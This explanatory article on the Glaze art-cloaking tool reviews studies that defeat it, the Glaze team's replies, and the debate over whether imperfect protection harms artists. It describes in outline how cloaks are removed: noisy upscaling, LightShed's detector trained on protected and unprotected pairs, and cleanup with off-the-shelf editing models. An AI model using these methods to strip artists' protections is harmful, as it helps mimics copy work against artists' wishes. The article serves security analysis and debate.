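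Shan and colleagues compressed the training pictures and upscaled only the pictures that the fine-tuned model generated. Hönig and colleagues' noisy upscaling repairs the training pictures themselves, so the model learns from clean-looking examples. Hönig and colleagues also found that an upscaler exaggerates the marks left by compression but removes random noise well, because its training included noisy pictures.

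The two studies also used different judges and asked them different questions, so their success rates cannot be converted into each other. Shan and colleagues asked artists whether the protection had succeeded, while Hönig and colleagues asked online workers which of two imitations was better. An illustrator might consider an imitation with a few incoherent brushstrokes a failure, and so count it as successful protection. The same picture could still win 40% of its comparisons with another imperfect imitation. A high protection success rate and a 40% success rate for the mimic could therefore describe the same pictures.

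Hönig and colleagues defend their choice of judges by arguing that ordinary people buy art, so an imitation that satisfies them can cost an artist money. This argument is convincing for prints and private commissions, but less so for concept artists, whose clients are art directors at film and game studios who judge images professionally.

### Versions 2.0 and 2.1, and what removal destroys

Hönig and colleagues had finished their survey before the Glaze team released version 2.0, so they tested the new version on only one artist's work. They chose Voloshin because the Glaze team's release notes had promised better protection for cartoons and other smooth art. The new cloaks were more visible, and noisy upscaling still gave what Hönig and colleagues called almost perfect style mimicry. But no judges rated the results, and the Glaze team's own tests suggest that smooth art is the easiest to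 purify.

The Glaze team agreed that noisy upscaling had some effect on both version 1 and version 2.0. Its main reservation was that the method removes the artist's detail along with the cloak. This does no harm in flat areas of colour, which contain little detail, but in textured paintings the model's generated detail replaces brushwork that was part of the style. The team found the damage especially bad in faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures.

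The team had found the reverse with IMPRESS, which struggled with smooth surfaces. The difference makes sense because IMPRESS adds small changes of its own, which show up on a smooth surface. An artist whose style resists one method may therefore be vulnerable to another.

Hönig and colleagues had checked for this kind of damage and found almost none. They applied noisy upscaling to twelve uncloaked originals, two by each of six artists, and asked judges to compare the results with the untouched works. The judges preferred the processed works 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% of the time for style. Twelve works are too few to rule out damage to textured painting, and a painter might notice losses that an online worker doesn't. But the damage seems to be small for a mimic who only needs to please the general public.

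Version 2.1 was changed to counter noisy upscaling. The Glaze team first tested it against their own imitation of the method, and later against the original code, which produced better pictures. They reported stronger protection than in earlier versions, though the attack's effect still varied widely between artists and was greatest for smooth styles such as anime. Hönig and colleagues accepted that 2.1 protects against the specific attacks in their paper. *GLEAN* (2024), by other researchers, describes a model trained to remove cloaks made by Glaze 2.1 and reports promising results.

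### LightShed and general-purpose image models

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on the protection tools being available to anyone. A mimic can run a tool on ordinary pictures to get matching protected and unprotected copies, then train a model on these pairs to recognise what the tool adds. LightShed first detects whether a picture is protected, then estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. A new version of a tool may require new training, but anyone who can download that version can make the training pairs.

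In its best-known result, LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade, the SAND Lab's other tool, and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The abstract also lists Glaze among the tools that LightShed works against, and according to a University of Cambridge announcement, neither Glaze nor Nightshade can reliably stop models from training on artists' work. However, both sources give the 99.98% figure only for Nightshade. The two tools alter pictures for different purposes, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for Glaze. Reliable detection of Glaze would matter a great deal because it would let a mimic train only on uncloaked pictures, and the detector in the 2023 tests was too inaccurate for that.

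By 2026 a mimic may not have needed a special tool to remove protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a short written request to clean them up. They tested six protection schemes, including watermarks and defences against face manipulation, but not Glaze. The closest comparison is Mist, which they tested on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings. After the paintings were cleaned, CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style in its top three for 74.6% of the imitations, up from 1.3%. A specialised removal method reached 48.2%.

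The Glaze team's complaints about IMPRESS apply here too, since the score is automated and Van Gogh is about as well represented in image generators' training data as any painter. Another test of Mist used human judges, but on pictures of cats. The judges did not significantly prefer imitations of unprotected pictures to imitations of protected, uncleaned ones. Because the protection had so little visible effect on the imitations, the test can't show much about removing it. It does count against LightShed, because more than 85% of the time the judges preferred imitations of unprotected pictures to imitations of pictures LightShed had cleaned.

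The more worrying result for Glaze is that newer and larger editing models generally removed more of the protection. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen two of the schemes by including an editing model when calculating the perturbations, much as Cao and colleagues had done with their round-trip test. Cleaning still succeeded on 83% of the pictures protected against face manipulation, and it completely removed the marks that the other scheme adds so that owners can trace their pictures.

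## Whether imperfect protection should be offered to artists

Hönig and colleagues reported that mimics could get past Glaze. They also argued that any tool of this kind will eventually fail, however often its makers improve it, and that artists who trust it may end up worse off than if they had no tool and stayed cautious. The Glaze team accepts much of the argument about eventual failure but rejects the claim that artists may end up worse off.

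### The artist has to move first

The argument goes back to the 2021 paper on face cloaks by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. The paper mainly targeted Fawkes, the SAND Lab's earlier tool for photographs, which by then had more than 500,000 downloads. Two of the paper's four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, later worked on the study of Glaze.

Researchers had been testing such tools as a game with one round. A user alters some photographs, a company trains a recognition model on them, and the user wins if the model fails to recognise them in a new, unaltered photograph. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described a game with many rounds, in which the user keeps posting pictures and the company keeps collecting them. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but only the company can apply a new method to old pictures, because it holds copies that the user can no longer alter.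 If a new method lets it train on everything it collected up to 2021, for example, it can ignore later, better-protected pictures until it finds a way around their protection too. The user's alterations therefore have to withstand every method that anyone invents while the pictures are still useful.

The company may not even have to look for one. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, from April 2021, made one recognition model fail every time. It did not work against MagFace, a model released a month earlier and trained without regard to Fawkes. Updating also did not restore protection for people who had used the older version of Fawkes. When half of a user's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new one, the model that had always failed against version 1.0 made mistakes only 6% of the time.

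Hönig and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Glaze, whose makers had already accepted it in their 2023 paper. The critics added that their best methods used only tools that existed when Glaze came out. A mimic who thought of combining those tools could have beaten Glaze from the first day.

The argument is somewhat weaker for styles than for faces. A recognition model trained on photographs of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30, but most artists in the lab's survey said their style had changed over their career. A mimic who defeats a ten-year-old cloak may get a style the artist no longer sells. One unprotected photograph was enough to undo much of a face cloak's protection, while fine-tuning on a style takes about 20 pictures. A few years' delay is therefore worth more to an artist than to someone hiding from facial recognition, though it is worth much less to an artist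 whose style has settled and whose early cloaked pictures others have already collected.

### False security, and the Glaze team's reply

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warned that some careful people might put their photographs online only because they trusted the cloak. Hönig and colleagues similarly warned that artists who trust a tool that doesn't work may think it is safe to release their pictures, which would make forgery easier.

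The Glaze team responded to the paper in a June 2024 note. They took the paper's key message to be that researchers should not release tools that might one day fail, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all."

The paper makes a narrower claim, that artists may be worse off if a tool leads them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. It calls for other kinds of protection but does not ask anyone to withdraw Glaze. Still, the team had some grounds for its reading. The abstract says that the tools "only provide a false sense of security", with no exception for artists who understand their limits. The paper also says that users of a technique widely publicised in the popular press need "exceptionally high degrees of confidence" that it works, a standard no existing style cloak meets.

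Carlini put the position more mildly in January 2025, in *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. He said a cloak does no harm to people who would put their pictures online anyway, but he worried about those who post only because they trust it. He thought people should use such tools if they know what they are getting. He compared the protection to encryption with a short key, which is better than none but only delays someone determined to break it.

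The Glaze team compared their tool to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which people find useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a security tool must be perfect, but it doesn't address the argument about who moves first. A spam filter checks each message as it arrives, so an update protects the user against later messages. A style cloak can't be updated on copies that other people already have. Carlini's comparison with encryption fits better, because someone who copies an encrypted file can also keep it until they are able to open it.

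The team's stronger point is that mimicry already hurts artists every day. Protection that fails in three years may still save commissions until then. The team also wrote that critics underestimated artists' resilience, and that most artists know the struggle is ongoing and will cloak their work again as needed. Shawn Shan made a similar point in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, calling the tools "far from future-proof" and saying that artists shouldn't "blindly trust" them.

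### Two artists

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an illustrator lives on commissions and has to post her work, while a painter sells little online and would keep his pictures private if Glaze did not exist. Mimicry would do either of them 40 units of harm, and without Glaze the chance of it is 50%. Posting brings the illustrator 30 units of benefit and the painter 10. Glaze's visible changes do each of them 1 unit of harm.

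| | Illustrator | Painter |
|---|---|---|
| No Glaze | 30 − 20 = 10 (posts) | 0 (keeps his work private) |
| Glaze cuts the chance of mimicry to 5% | 30 − 2 − 1 = 27 | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 |
| Glaze cuts it to 20% | 30 − 8 − 1 = 21 | 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 |
| Glaze cuts it to 40% | 30 − 16 − 1 = 13 | 10 − 16 − 1 = −7 |
| Glaze has no effect | 30 − 20 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 20 − 1 = −11 |

The illustrator benefits from Glaze even if it works badly, and if it does nothing, her only loss is the visible changes to her pictures. The painter is better off with Glaze as long as the actual chance of mimicry stays below 22.5%. Above that, he would be better off not posting his pictures. A weak tool can therefore harm him, as the critics say, but an imperfect one can still help him because he gains something by posting, and their paper gives little attention to that gain. However, the chance of mimicry has to cover the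 whole time that copies of his pictures are in circulation, including after somebody finds a better way to remove the cloak.

Nobody seems to have counted how many artists are in each position. In the lab's survey, about half of the artists who posted their work online had cut back on posting or expected to. A tool like Glaze might have changed their minds, as its makers intended. But if Glaze keeps more artists online, the critics' warning applies to more of them.

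Other artists fall in between and would post without Glaze, but more cautiously. Most of those surveyed already used watermarks or low-resolution copies. If some of them now post large, clean files because they trust Glaze, they are taking on part of the painter's risk. Renato Roldan, a storyboard artist and former video game art director, told ABC News that he uses Glaze before adding work to his portfolio, but still posts less than he used to because "we are super exposed now". Karla Ortiz told the same reporter that artists "need a way to be able to exist online", and she is also suing the makers of image generators. Neither seems to consider Glaze enough by itself, though two artists who gave interviews can't represent everyone who downloaded it.

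Most artists in the lab's survey accepted mild cloaks, but the Glaze Project warns that the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Noisy upscaling also works best on these areas, so an artist who draws cartoons may get the most visible damage and the weakest protection. For a textured oil painting, the damage is probably less visible and the protection stronger.

### Whether a cloak deters mimics

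A cloak could also be worthwhile if it made mimicry too much trouble. Ben Zhao had hoped that removing a cloak would take enough effort to deter most mimics, but noisy upscaling needs only ordinary tools and a little knowledge. Cloaks now mostly deter people who don't know how to remove them or can't be bothered to.

There may be many people who would not try to remove Glaze's cloak. Carlini gave the example of a company that respects an artist's request not to collect her pictures, but picks up copies that someone else has posted elsewhere. The company is unlikely to remove the cloak deliberately, though it might defeat it by accident if it changed its training method for an unrelated reason. A mimic who sets out to replace artists will remove the cloak, and Carlini did not expect artists to win against such a person.

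Shan and his colleagues, by contrast, expect the tools to help against developers who ignore the law. They told ABC News that lawsuits and regulation might restrain the largest companies, but that cloaks would still help against smaller developers outside the United States, who might ignore both. Carlini's account is more convincing here, because such developers have little reason to leave a cloak in place, and removing one is easy. Shan also argued, about Nightshade in particular, that the tools give artists some leverage while laws are still developing. That argument doesn't depend on stopping every mimic.

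It is hard to find out whether any company has changed its behaviour because of Glaze. According to 80 Level, a trade publication for digital artists, OpenAI described the use of Glaze and Nightshade as abuse. The company had evidently noticed the tools, but that doesn't show they had damaged its models. 80 Level also pointed out that only the AI developers could say for certain, and they had little interest in doing so.

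The two sides have similar views on the longer term. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues thought only legislation could protect people from facial recognition, and Hönig and colleagues hoped for better non-technical protection for artists. The Glaze Project describes its tool as help for artists until legal and regulatory efforts take hold. Jinghui Chen, who worked on IMPRESS, told ABC News that such tools would grow "weaker and weaker" as AI improved, but called them a first step.

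### The exchange of 2024

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze team about their results before making the paper public in June 2024. The team thanked them for testing the program rigorously and disclosing the attack responsibly. In its note, the team promised to release version 2.1, with changes to resist noisy upscaling, later the same day and to update WebGlaze that week. The new version could protect only pictures that artists cloaked from then on. Hönig and colleagues made this objection in the paper, which later appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

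The team called the changes in 2.1 "short term tweaks" and said they were planning a stronger update. When they announced the next version, 2.2, on Glaze's home page, they didn't mention stronger protection.

The two groups also exchanged some code, but not Glaze's source code. Hönig and colleagues wrote that the Glaze team was "unable to share" it, while the Glaze Project describes keeping it secret as a deliberate choice.

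Secrecy probably makes some attacks harder, especially those that depend on knowing exactly how the program computes a cloak. But it could not stop noisy upscaling, which requires no knowledge of Glaze. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also pointed out in 2021 that attackers can run any publicly released tool and learn from its output, as LightShed later did. Closed code also makes honest testing harder, as the weak copy of Glaze in the IMPRESS study showed. This harms artists, among others, because they depend on such tests to know how far to trust Glaze.

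The disagreement soon became more personal. On 27 June 2024, SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich where three of the paper's four authors worked, published a blog post about Glaze's security called "Glazing over security". It suggested that the actions of Glaze's makers "may not be in the best interest of their users". That month Carlini also published an essay, "Why I Attack", about his motives for security research, according to the episode notes for Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*. One of the hosts of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever later called the affair "a brief full disclosure spat".

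When Hönig and colleagues looked for judges, they found that many artists did not want to take part. A few did look at imitations of their own work and agreed that the methods had succeeded. Stas Voloshin and Gregory Fromenteau let the researchers print their art in the paper. According to the University of Cambridge, the makers of LightShed also hoped that publicity would make creative workers aware of the problems with these tools.

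Artists who rely on the Glaze Project's website get mixed advice. Its page explaining the program says that Glaze is not a permanent solution, cites the 2021 paper on faces, and lists both IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks. But it also says that resizing a picture or adding noise won't break Glaze, and that attackers will struggle unless they know exactly which features the cloak has changed. Noisy upscaling resizes the picture and adds noise without any such knowledge, and the same page says that it had "significant results" against version 1.1.
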